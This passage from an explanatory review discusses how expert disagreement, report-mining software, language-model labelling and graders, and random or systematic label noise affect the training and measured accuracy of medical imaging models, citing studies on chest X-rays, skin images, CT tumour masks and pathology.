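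Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the last five hours and, in one version, counted an average of C or milder as a prediction that the patient would leave alive. Under this looser rule, the selected labels were only slightly better than the full majority vote.

Learnable labels can also be wrong. A consultant who gave an A to every patient without blood-pressure drugs and an E to every patient on them would be easy for a model to imitate, but would misjudge many patients. Two consultants' labels can also both be learnable and still disagree. One of the consultants with the most learnable labels gave a C to 2 of the 60 cases, while another gave it to 22. The agreement between the models trained on their labels was low, with a kappa of 0.27.

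The small training set is another serious limitation. One consultant gave the most severe grade, E, only once, so the model trained on that consultant's labels had a single example of it. With so few cases, changing a handful of labels could noticeably change a model. No consultant scored the same cases twice, so the study can't show how much two models would differ if they were trained on the same consultant's labels from different days. The study gives good reason to check how much a model depends on the choice of expert, but it doesn't yet justify discarding the labels of experts whose grading is hard for a model to reproduce.

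### When a biopsy or outcome can replace opinion

For diseases that doctors define by the appearance of tissue, a biopsy can expose errors that a whole panel shares. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network on a public collection of magnified skin images. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, only 0 to 3 shared errors would be expected. They then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

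On the difficult images, the dermatologists' majority vote recognised 31 of 58 melanomas, called 18 of them ordinary moles, and recognised none of 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. On the easier images it recognised 9 of 10 melanomas. Of the 254 difficult images whose labels could be traced, 245 were labelled by tissue examination, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the errors. Labels taken from the majority vote would have recorded many cancers as harmless, and a model that repeated those errors would have scored well.

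The study used these images because the networks had failed on them, so it doesn't show how often a majority of dermatologists is wrong in general. The dermatologists also had less information than in a clinic, where they could have examined the patient.

A biopsy still depends on human judgement, because a pathologist has to interpret it. This is a small problem for invasive breast cancer, but the American pathologists matched the specialists' diagnosis of atypia only about half the time. Most healthy patients also have no biopsy result. Doctors usually biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a collection of only biopsied lesions leaves out the ones that doctors dismissed, including any cancers they missed.

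A later outcome is a useful check on a label if it follows closely from the condition in question and treatment is unlikely to change it. Death is easy to record but is a poor check on a severity score, because a patient whom a consultant correctly scored as E may survive if the treatment works. Sylolypavan and colleagues note that many patients are extremely ill when they arrive in intensive care but don't die within the hour.

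The choice also depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants to predict who will die in the next hour can train a model directly on its records of deaths, without consultants' scores. If it wants a model that judges how ill patients are now, it still needs clinicians to define and assign the grades, although patients' outcomes can reveal some mistakes.

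## Can medical reports or AI models supply the labels instead?

Radiologists write a report on almost every scan, and a program that picks out the findings in the text can label a whole archive without anyone looking at the images again. Programs labelled three widely used American collections of chest X-rays this way: ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images), CheXpert (224,316) and MIMIC-CXR (377,110). At one minute per image, a doctor would need almost 12,000 hours to label all these images.

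### How software reads a report

According to Rafferty and Rajan's *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rule-based programs labelled these collections. ChestX-ray14 used NegBio, and the other two used the CheXpert labeller, which looks for 14 findings. Each program searches the report for words that name a finding and classifies each mention by whether the radiologist affirmed, denied or doubted it. It then combines the mentions into one label per finding.

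Negation causes many of the errors. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the program labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Four words separate "no" from "pneumonia", and "no" grammatically modifies "consolidation", so a simple rule can easily miss the connection.

Hedged wording is harder, because even a person may not know what the radiologist meant. "Cannot exclude effusion" might mean that the radiologist suspects fluid around the lung, or only that the image is blurred. CheXpert gives such findings a separate "uncertain" label, while ChestX-ray14 often labels them as either present or absent. Anyone who trains a model on CheXpert then has to decide whether to treat "uncertain" as present, absent or a third category, or to leave those cases out.

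Radiologists leave some findings out of their reports. A radiologist who only needs to check the position of a feeding tube may not mention a slightly enlarged heart that several earlier reports described. If the program treats an unmentioned finding as absent, it will record a normal heart. Better language software can't correct this error, because the information isn't in the text.

A report also covers a whole examination, which may include several images. The program gives them all the same labels, so a frontal X-ray can be labeled "effusion" even if the fluid is visible only in the side view.

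### An audit by two radiologists

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist looked at 120 X-rays per collection, 20 for each of six labels, and either accepted the label or proposed another. The table gives the share of labels each radiologist accepted.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR: radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR: radiologist 2 | CheXpert: radiologist 1 | CheXpert: radiologist 2 |
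|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All six | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

The bottom row makes the collections look worse than they are, because it counts rare labels, which were the least reliable, as much as common ones. Rafferty and Rajan also report how common each label was in the X-rays they used to train models. Weighting the labels by frequency raises agreement to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. These estimates are rough because each label was checked on only 20 images, so one image changes a label's figure by five percentage points.

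The result in the lung cancer row is also partly due to Rafferty and Rajan treating the collections' label "lung lesion", which includes harmless growths, as lung cancer. Even without that row, the radiologists accepted only 52% to 65% of the labels.

The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. Some of the apparent label noise therefore reflects the difficulty of reading chest X-rays.

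To find out how much of the disagreement came from the software, Rafferty and Rajan went back to the original reports. For the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist had rejected the label, the report supported the radiologist's alternative in 64 and the recorded label in only 5. The pattern was similar for MIMIC-CXR, although the published counts add up to 74 rather than the expected 71. In most disputed cases, then, the doctor who wrote the report agreed with the auditing radiologist, and the program had misread the report.

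The audit mostly tested whether a disease recorded in the labels was present in the image. Only the 20 "no finding" images from each collection could show that the labels had missed every sign of disease, so the audit provides little evidence of how often that happens.

### Do newer language models read reports better?

Large language models handle negation and unusual phrasing much better than simple rules. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of labelling 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The reports came from a network of 14 hospitals around Heidelberg, where radiologists had filled in a template with 14 fields. A report counted as correct only if all 14 labels matched the reference standard.

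| Method | Reports fully correct | Time for all reports | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,230 |
| Rules alone | 91.3% | Under 1 second | Not measured |
| Language models alone (average of 22) | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 |
| Rules, then a language model | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 |

The combined method fills in as many fields as it can with the rules and passes only the rest to the language model, for instance when a radiologist typed free text instead of choosing an option.

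The average of 85.1% includes very small models, one of which got only 54.3% of the reports fully right. GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, reached 96.1% without any rules, slightly more than the radiologists. A hospital would choose one of the better models, so the average is a poor guide to the accuracy it could expect.

The 98.5% could be inflated, because Fink and colleagues built the reference standard from the rules' own output. Two radiologists corrected the fields that the rules had flagged as invalid, but nobody checked the others. If the rules recorded a clot in the wrong lung without flagging the field, the error became part of the reference standard. The combined method would repeat the error and be scored as correct, while a radiologist who read the report correctly would be scored as wrong. Fink and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that it may be smaller with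 a fixed template. The comparison still can't show that the combined method is more accurate than radiologists.

This problem is too small to explain the difference in cost. The figures exclude the work of writing and maintaining the rules, but a hospital can spread that work over many thousands of reports. Ordinary free-text reports would be a harder test because rules work best when everyone fills in the same template.

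Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on free text in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, using 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The task was to find each mention of 12 alert words, such as "fracture" or "pneumothorax", and decide whether the radiologist had ruled the problem out.

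The instructions had to specify how to interpret hedged phrases. "Infarct cannot be excluded" counted as a possible problem, while "No CT evidence of acute infarct", followed by a suggestion of an MRI scan if needed, counted as ruled out.

GPT-5.3 Chat, given written instructions and ten worked examples, had an F1 score of 0.974. Three much smaller models, each trained on 4,200 reports labelled by people, had best scores between 0.982 and 0.985. Some of that small lead may come from the reference standard, because the same doctor had originally labelled all the reports. The small models could learn that doctor's habits from thousands of examples, while GPT-5.3 Chat was given only ten.

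Labelling the 4,200 reports with GPT-5.3 Chat would cost about $76, plus 6 to 12 hours of a doctor's time to refine the instructions. Labelling them by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. At the earlier budget's rate of $155 an hour, the total would be roughly $1,000 to $1,900 with the model and $9,800 to $19,500 by hand.

Weng and colleagues also used the large models' answers to train the small ones, which are far cheaper to run. This usually worked well, but the small models learned some of the large models' mistakes. In one comparison, a small model trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels made 29 errors that its counterpart trained on human labels did not. GPT-5.3 Chat had made 13 of those errors too.

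The errors that Rafferty and Rajan found in the older collections are therefore largely avoidable today, and relabelling the reports would cost little. But even a perfect reading of a report would miss whatever the original radiologist overlooked or left out.

### Teaching a model to outline tumours from text

Reports rarely describe a tumour's exact edges, so they can't directly replace a mask, but they often give the tumour's size and location. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Report Supervision*, found a way to train a tumour-outlining model on those details.

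A language model first extracts the number of tumours, their diameters and the organ or part of an organ containing each one. A radiologist checked its output for 447 reports and found it 96% accurate. Another model outlines the organs, which is much easier than outlining tumours. The tumour model then learns from two penalties, one for the wrong volume and one for the wrong size, number or location.

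For the volume penalty, the software converts the reported diameter into a volume. If the report gives only one diameter, it assumes a ball, so a 20 mm tumour has a volume of 20³ × π / 6, or about 4,189 mm³. It then adds up the tumour probabilities that the model gives to the voxels inside the organ, so that a voxel with a probability of 50% counts as half a voxel of tumour. The basic penalty is:

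penalty = |marked volume − reported volume| / (marked volume + reported volume + 500)

The 500 mm³ keeps the calculation stable for tiny tumours. The software also subtracts a small allowance, so the model pays nothing for being up to about 10% too low, or slightly too high. For the 20 mm tumour, the results are:

| Volume the model marks | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 mm³ | 0.84 |
| 2,000 mm³ | 0.28 |
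| 4,000 mm³ | 0 |
| 8,000 mm³ | 0.25 |

The loss function penalises the model far more for missing the tumour altogether than for drawing it at twice its real volume. A separate term penalises any tumour the model marks outside the organ.

A model could satisfy the volume penalty by marking scattered specks that total 4,000 mm³, but the other penalty prevents this. The software moves a ball with the reported diameter across the organ to find where the model's tumour probabilities inside it have the highest total. It then enlarges the ball by 20%, selects the most probable voxels inside it until they fill 80% of the reported volume, and trains the model to label those voxels as tumour. It leaves a narrow margin unpenalised and trains the model to label everything else as healthy. If the report lists several tumours, the software places the largest first.

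Training this way could reinforce the model's errors, because its own guess determines the ball's position and early guesses are often wrong. Bassi and colleagues argue that such mistakes don't accumulate. Mistaking a loop of bowel for a tumour may go unpenalised in one patient, but the same mistake is penalised in every scan whose report mentions no tumour.

Adding reports improved the results, at least for the pancreas. With 344 pancreatic tumour masks, adding about 2,200 reports on pancreatic tumours raised the F1 score for detection from 0.82 to 0.91 at a hospital whose scans the model had never seen. The average Dice score rose from 0.51 to 0.59. With only 50 masks, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67 and Dice from 0.38 to 0.49. That test had just 100 scans. For kidney tumours, reports made almost no difference with 50 masks and helped modestly with about 1,700.

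Reports also helped when masks were plentiful. Eight radiologists had spent five years drawing 3,488 pancreatic tumour masks at Johns Hopkins. The researchers then added 41,418 scans with reports, which took about a month to collect. On scans from a Swiss hospital, the model then found 80% of tumours, up from 72%, with no loss of specificity.

The method tolerates some misread reports. When Bassi and colleagues corrupted the details from 10% of the tumour reports, the AUC fell by at most 5 points. But when a very small language model read the reports, the tumour model often did worse than one trained on masks alone.

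### From reports to 1,153 masks

*Merlin Plus* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team used this method to create masks for tumours in nine organs, including the spleen, bladder and stomach. Public collections had few or no masks of these tumours, so no existing model could produce a useful first draft. The team started from 25,494 CT scans with reports and worked in cycles:

1. Train a model on the scans and reports alone, without any masks.
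2. Let the model outline the tumours that the reports mention.
3. Adjust each outline automatically to fit the reported size, number and place.
4. Send the outlines that needed the most adjustment to radiologists for correction.
5. Retrain the model on the reports and the corrected masks, and repeat from step 2.

Four radiologists produced 1,153 masks in five months. To measure the time saved, one radiologist annotated 20 scans both by hand and by correcting the model's masks. Correcting the model's masks took 3 minutes instead of 16 for scans with only small tumours (up to 2 cm), and 18 minutes instead of 52 for scans with larger ones. At those speeds, 1,153 masks would take 58 to 346 hours with the model's help and 307 to 999 hours by hand, depending on the mix of tumour sizes.

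The accuracy of the masks is less clear. When two radiologists outlined the same tumours, the average Dice score between their masks was only 0.53. Bassi and colleagues point out that CT is not the usual way to look for many of these cancers.

*RT-Super* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds information from a patient's other scans. A tumour that is barely visible in one scan may be obvious in a later one, which can help the model locate it in the earlier scan. When trained on spleen, oesophagus and uterus tumours without any masks, it had an average Dice score of 0.30 at an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 0.16 for the original method. A score of 0.30 is still too low to replace a radiologist's outline.

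Pretraining is an older way to use unlabelled scans. Developers hide parts of an image and train a model to fill them in, or train it to match each image with its report. The model learns what normal anatomy looks like, so it should need fewer labelled examples to learn a specific task.

Pretraining doesn't always improve a model. In the *Report Supervision* experiments with 344 pancreatic masks, a model pretrained to restore altered scans had an F1 score of 0.77 at the unfamiliar hospital, lower than the 0.82 of a model with no pretraining. Pretraining on matched images and reports gave 0.83. Bassi and colleagues tested these methods as competitors to their own, and other pretraining methods might have done better.

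### Does a suggested label sway the person who checks it?

Merlin Plus relies on pre-annotation, in which software proposes a label and a clinician accepts or corrects it. This saves time, but a clinician who sees a plausible answer first may not look as hard for a different one.

Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used pre-annotation to build the REVEAL-CXR dataset, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, extracted abnormal findings from 13,735 chest X-ray reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 labels. The team selected 1,000 X-rays with at least one label. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked the labels against the images without seeing the reports. Three of them reviewed each X-ray independently and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

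For 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, fewer than two of the three radiologists chose "agree all", so they clearly weren't approving whatever the software proposed. The figure isn't an error rate for single labels, because the X-rays had 2.2 labels on average, one doubtful label was enough to prevent full agreement, and the radiologists were told to choose "agree mostly" for plausible but subtle findings.

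Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 between individual radiologists and the majority. This overstates how well the radiologists agreed with each other, because each one's own vote counted towards the majority. Three people answering at random would each match the majority about three-quarters of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.5. If each radiologist chose "agree all" for about 40% of the X-rays, a kappa of 0.622 with the majority corresponds to a kappa of about 0.25 between two radiologists.

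The final benchmark contains 200 of the 381 X-rays on which at least two radiologists had fully agreed with the software. Language models therefore proposed every answer in it. If a report left out a faint nodule and the radiologists accepted the list without searching for more, the nodule is missing from the benchmark too. No radiologists labelled the same X-rays without suggestions, so the project can't show how often this happened.

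In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, the engineers' and radiologists' merged masks were so similar that the researchers thought the software's suggested outlines had influenced both groups. But merging masks also removes individual mistakes, and the team that drew the reference masks may have followed different rules for drawing edges. Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions.

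The timing test for Merlin Plus included both conditions, but it measured speed, not whether the outlines changed. These tumours would be good cases for checking this, because when two radiologists' masks have a Dice score of only 0.53, many outlines are defensible, and a radiologist has little reason to move an edge the software has already drawn.

A radiologist who is swayed by software may still produce more accurate labels overall than one working alone. Suppose software labels 1,000 films and gets 150 wrong, while a radiologist working alone would get 100 wrong. When checking the software's labels, the radiologist corrects 90 mistakes, accepts the other 60 and adds none. The final labels are 6% wrong, compared with 10% if the radiologist had worked alone.

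All 60 remaining errors came from the software. If its developers test it against these labels, it will appear to be right on 91% of films when it is right on 85%. A rival product that gets those 60 films right will be marked wrong on them. Pre-annotation is therefore safer for training data than for a test set. A project that can't label its whole test set from scratch can have clinicians label a random part of it without suggestions, and compare the results.

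### Language models as graders

A chatbot's reply has no radiology report to supply a label, and grading replies by hand takes physicians a long time, so developers increasingly have another language model do it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test of medical chatbots, has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Grading 11 chatbots requires 825,000 decisions, which would take physicians about 2,300 hours at ten seconds per decision.

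The two language models that graded the HealthBench Professional answers gave average scores only 3.2 points apart. This is encouraging, but two graders can give similar averages while scoring many individual answers differently, and both can miss the same errors. A 3.2-point gap is also enough to change which of two similar chatbots scores higher.

Zheng and colleagues built two graders for their test. One is GPT-5.1, which follows written instructions, and the other is a much smaller model that they trained on more than 52,000 decisions by physicians. They chose GPT-5.1 as the main grader partly because it is stricter, which makes the chatbots' scores conservative. GPT-5.1 also had no training on the test's own labels.

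If a grader is equally strict with every chatbot, the ranking may not change much, but strictness matters when a score depends on a cut-off. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 10 criteria for their main score, and answers that meet fewer score zero. GPT-5.1 grades more strictly than physicians do, so an answer that physicians would credit with 11 criteria could get only 9 from GPT-5.1 and score zero.

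The same mismatch affects the comparison between chatbots and doctors. GPT-5.1 graded the chatbots' answers, which met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria, while other physicians graded the physicians' answers, which met 34.0%. GPT-5.1's strictness can't explain the chatbots' lead, which would probably be wider if GPT-5.1 graded both. A bias toward the way chatbots write could explain some of it, and one of the 11 chatbots, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as the grader. Having physicians grade a sample of the chatbots' answers would help settle the question.

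Such a check should report kappa as well as the percentage of matching decisions. On the original HealthBench, a grader that marked every criterion as met without reading the reply would agree with a physician 77% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. A second physician would agree only slightly more often.

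## What do wrong labels do to a model and to its measured accuracy?

Wrong labels in training data can make a model worse, and wrong labels in test data can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the errors are random, a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, but testing it against labels of the same quality won't show this.

### Random errors in training

Suppose someone randomly flips 20% of the labels on a set of chest X-rays, with "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" labels equally likely to be flipped. A rule that is right for every patient now disagrees with 20% of the labels. A rule that is wrong for 10% of patients disagrees with 26%. That total is the 18% where the rule is right but the label is wrong (0.9 × 0.2) plus the 8% where the rule is wrong but the label is right (0.1 × 0.8). The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so training a model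 to minimize disagreements still favors that rule.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved this in general for yes-or-no labels. If random errors flip a share e of the labels, then for any rule:

disagreement with the labels = e + (1 − 2e) × true error rate

As long as e is below one half, a rule with a lower true error rate also has a lower disagreement rate, so the noise doesn't change the best dividing line between the two classes. When e is one half, the last term is zero and the labels contain no information.

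The price is more data. In the example, the noise narrowed the gap between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 6. Chance variation in a sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Labels flipped at random | Data needed, compared with almost no noise |
|---|---|
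| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full formula for a model that chooses from N candidate rules, one of which is always right:

examples sufficient = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / [ε² × (1 − 2e)²]

Here ε is the error rate the chosen rule must stay below, and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to do so. With 1,000 candidate rules and ε and δ both set at 5%, about 13,000 examples are enough at 10% noise and about 212,000 at 40%. These numbers are guaranteed to be enough even in the worst case, and many tasks will need fewer. Neural networks don't choose from a short list of rules, so the factor in the table is only a rough guide for them.

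### Errors in one direction

Readers often err more in one direction than the other, for example by missing faint disease more often than they report disease that isn't there. If 60% of patients with similar-looking X-rays have pneumonia, the best answer for all of these X-rays is "pneumonia". But if readers miss 30% of pneumonias and raise no false alarms, only 42% of the X-rays are labelled "pneumonia" (0.6 × 0.7), and a model trained on those labels will answer "no pneumonia". It will answer "pneumonia" only when the true probability is above 71% (0.5/0.7) instead of 50%, and more data with the same errors won't correct this. If 20% of the labels were instead wrong at random, 56% of the X-rays would be labelled "pneumonia", which is still a majority.

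This is easy to repair if readers miss the same share of every kind of pneumonia. The model still ranks films correctly from least to most suspicious, so its AUC is unaffected. A developer who knows the miss rate can lower the decision threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as positive, from 0.5 to 0.35. But if readers mainly miss small or faint pneumonias, the model also learns to rank those films too low, and no single threshold can correct that.

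The shift matters only when the image leaves some doubt about the diagnosis. Diochnos shows that when one of the candidate rules is always right, learning takes no more data with errors that an adversary chooses within a random share of the labels than with purely random errors. Such a rule rarely exists for medical images, because patients whose images look identical can have different diseases.

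### How large networks memorise wrong labels

A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. It usually first learns patterns that many images share, then gradually memorises the exceptions. Its accuracy on new patients therefore rises at first and later falls, even as it matches the training labels more closely.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels using PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They changed some of the training labels, trained an ordinary network on them, and tested it against the original test labels. The wrong labels were random in one version and plausible mistakes in the other, usually the class that another network ranked most likely after the true one.

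| Noise in the training labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the stopping point chosen with noisy labels | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| 50% random | 94% | 93% | 52% |
| 20% plausible | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| 50% plausible | 77% | 76% | 57% |

With 50% random noise, the network reached 94% accuracy, then lost over 40 points as it memorised the wrong labels. The correct label was still by far the most common one for each kind of tissue, because the wrong labels were spread over many classes. Developers could have avoided most of the loss without any clean labels by stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of equally noisy labels was highest (third column).

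Stopping training early helped much less when the same share of labels was wrong but the mistakes were plausible. Half the labels were wrong, and most of the wrong ones named the same similar tissue, so the network couldn't distinguish the correct label from the wrong one and its accuracy never exceeded 77%.

### Experiments that changed the labels

Wrong training labels had a similar effect on chest X-ray classification. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) changed 10% to 40% of the training labels in the Vietnamese X-ray collection, mostly by erasing findings that readers had marked, and left the test labels unchanged. The model started from DINOv3, a network that Meta had pretrained on unlabeled ordinary images. Its average AUC over 11 labels was 0.903 with the original labels, 0.847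 at 10% noise and 0.779 at 40%.

A model first trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled everyday photographs, dropped only from 0.864 to 0.807. The network that was clearly better with clean labels was worse with very noisy ones, so a developer can't assume that the best model on carefully labelled data will also be best on carelessly labelled data. The exact figures probably depend partly on which labels were changed, since DINOv3 lost almost 6 points at 10% noise and almost nothing more at 20%.

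Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, compared labelling errors that all go in one direction with random ones. They used 78,278 half-minute pulse recordings from intensive-care patients, which annotators labelled as good or bad quality. When fewer than 10,000 labels were wrong, errors in one direction harmed a neural network more than the same number of random errors, as the theory predicts. Labelling bad recordings as good did the most harm.

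Neural networks lost less accuracy to the noise than older methods, one of which lost up to 30%. This is consistent with the evidence on memorisation, because Ding and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set instead of the last one. Even 10% noise made the networks' predictions less confident. A network trained on the original labels gave almost every recording with a disturbance a score near zero, while networks trained on noisy labels gave these recordings scattered scores.

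*MPVT+*, a study of liver tumours, found an average Dice score of 0.75 when all the training masks were clean and lower scores when half or all of them were noisy.

In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of image model on the same CheXpert images, using labels from three programs that read the radiologists' reports. They tested each version on 500 examinations that radiologists had labelled from the images. The newest program, VisualCheXbert, had an average F1 score of 0.73 against the radiologists' labels, compared with 0.55 for the next best. With VisualCheXbert's labels, the image model's average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87.

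The results for single findings are more informative:

| Finding | F1 of labels: older programs | F1 of labels: VisualCheXbert | AUC of model: older programs | AUC of model: VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening of the central chest | 0.10–0.23 | 0.73 | 0.30–0.73 | 0.85 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) | 0.30–0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.84 |
| Lung opacity (any pale area) | 0.67–0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.91 |
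| Fluid around the lung | 0.65–0.66 | 0.65 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.90 |

The model improved most where the old labels had been worst. For lung opacity, much better labels made no clear difference, perhaps because the old ones were already good enough for a training set of this size. The model trained on labels that counted every "uncertain" mention as present had an AUC of 0.30 for widening of the central chest. This is worse than guessing, because the model usually ranked healthy patients above those with the finding. Systematic labeling errors can cause this kind of damage, and a larger data set can't repair it.

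### How real errors differ from simulated ones

Most of these experiments flipped labels at random or by a simple rule, while clinicians make most of their errors on difficult cases. In *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a public collection of 5,856 X-rays from children and found about 200 that their models repeatedly failed to learn. An independent radiologist then examined 100 of these difficult X-rays and 100 others without seeing the recorded labels. The radiologist's agreement with the recorded labels, measured by kappa, was 0.05 for the difficult X-rays and 0.65 for the others.

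This shows that doubtful labels can be concentrated in a small group of images. It doesn't prove that the recorded labels were wrong, since the radiologist may have erred and the company behind the study uses the method in its own product.

Simulations that researchers describe as realistic may not reproduce this. Ma and colleagues generated plausible mistakes with a method in which the image determines which wrong label it is likely to get, but the chance of getting a wrong label at all is drawn at random, so an obvious tumour is as likely to be mislabelled as a borderline one. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) uses the same method but describes the errors as concentrated on ambiguous images. With 50% random noise, its new type of model was 89.8% accurate on the bowel-tissue images, compared with 58.0% for the best competitor. The paper doesn't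 claim a similar lead for the plausible mistakes.

Which remedies work best depends on whether the label errors are simulated or real. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods for training on noisy labels. Methods that filter out labels that are hard for a network to fit, on the assumption that these are probably wrong, did best on simulated noise. On three datasets with real errors, including retinal photographs that community health workers had labelled and experts later corrected, the two best methods kept every label but limited how closely the network could fit it.

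A likely reason is that a filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult or unusual image. In a collection of skin images with 20% simulated noise, one popular filter, Co-teaching, discarded every correctly labelled image of two of the seven classes early in training. The model then recognised no cases of either class, and its best overall accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary training on all the labels. The collections with real errors differed in other ways too, so the type of noise may not explain the whole change in ranking.

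Some projects now use real label errors. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses conflicts between two sets of chest X-ray labels. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for segmentation masks, designed for hospitals that train a model together without pooling their data.

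### Testing against imperfect labels

Angluin and Laird's formula also applies to testing. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients and the test labels are right for 90%, with independent errors. The model and the labels would be expected to disagree for 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% of patients, so the model would appear to be 86% accurate. That 86% consists of the 85.5% of patients for whom both are right and the 0.5% for whom both are wrong.

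The result changes if the model and the labels tend to be wrong about the same patients. For yes-or-no labels that are 90% accurate, the possibilities include:

| Model's true accuracy | Its errors | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90% |
| 95% | Never on the same cases as the label errors | 85% |
| 95% | Independent of the label errors | 86% |
| 95% | All on cases where the label is also wrong | 95% |
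| 90% | Exactly the same as the label errors | 100% |

The least accurate model in the table gets the highest score. This could happen if the same readers, with the same habits, labelled both the training and test sets. Petersen and colleagues point out that a test set with the same systematic errors as the training set can't reveal that the model has learned the wrong dividing line.

If the errors are independent, a developer can use the same formula to estimate true accuracy from apparent accuracy. The estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of the labels, which few projects know to within two percentage points. For an apparent accuracy of 86%, the estimated true accuracy is 97% if the labels are 88% accurate, 95% if they are 90% accurate, and 93% if they are 92% accurate.

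### When the disease is rare

Labels that are nearly always right can still give a very misleading result for a rare disease. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. A perfect model flags exactly the 200 patients who have it.

| | Label says disease | Label says no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
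| Disease absent | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

According to the labels, 474 patients have the disease, and the perfect model flags 180 of them. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 38%, even though it matches the labels for 96.9% of all patients. A developer who saw this result might try to reduce the 294 apparent misses, which would mean training the model to produce false positives.

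Most of the problem comes from false positives in the labels. Only 3% of healthy patients are wrongly labelled as having the disease, but there are so many healthy patients that these false positives outnumber the real cases. If every real case were labelled correctly but the false positives remained, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would rise only to 40%. If the labels' specificity were 99.7% instead, the apparent sensitivity would be 86%. The original labels would also do little harm with a more common disease, since at a prevalence of 20% the apparent sensitivity would be 88%.

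### Image or report as the reference

The choice of reference standard can also change which model appears best. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues collected 650 chest X-rays and their reports from hospitals in Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports or any patient history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the reports without the images.

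The labels from the images and the labels from the reports often differed. Of 794 findings that were positive on the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of 618 that were positive in the reports, 40% were negative on the images. Which source had more positives depended on the finding. The reports left out most of the atelectasis that the radiologists saw on the images, but they mentioned consolidation much more often than the radiologists saw it.

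For consolidation, the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on how to label the reports (kappa 0.94), but kappa between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22, so careless reading of the reports can't explain the mismatch. The doctor who wrote the report often knew the patient's history and could conclude that a pale area was consolidation, while a radiologist with only the image might reasonably call the same area "lung opacity".

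Fytas and colleagues then tested a range of existing models against both references. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity it was 0.77 against the images and 0.73 to 0.74 against the reports. The models did better against the image labels even though most of them had learned from report-derived labels. A model that receives only the image can't recover what the doctor knew from the patient's history.

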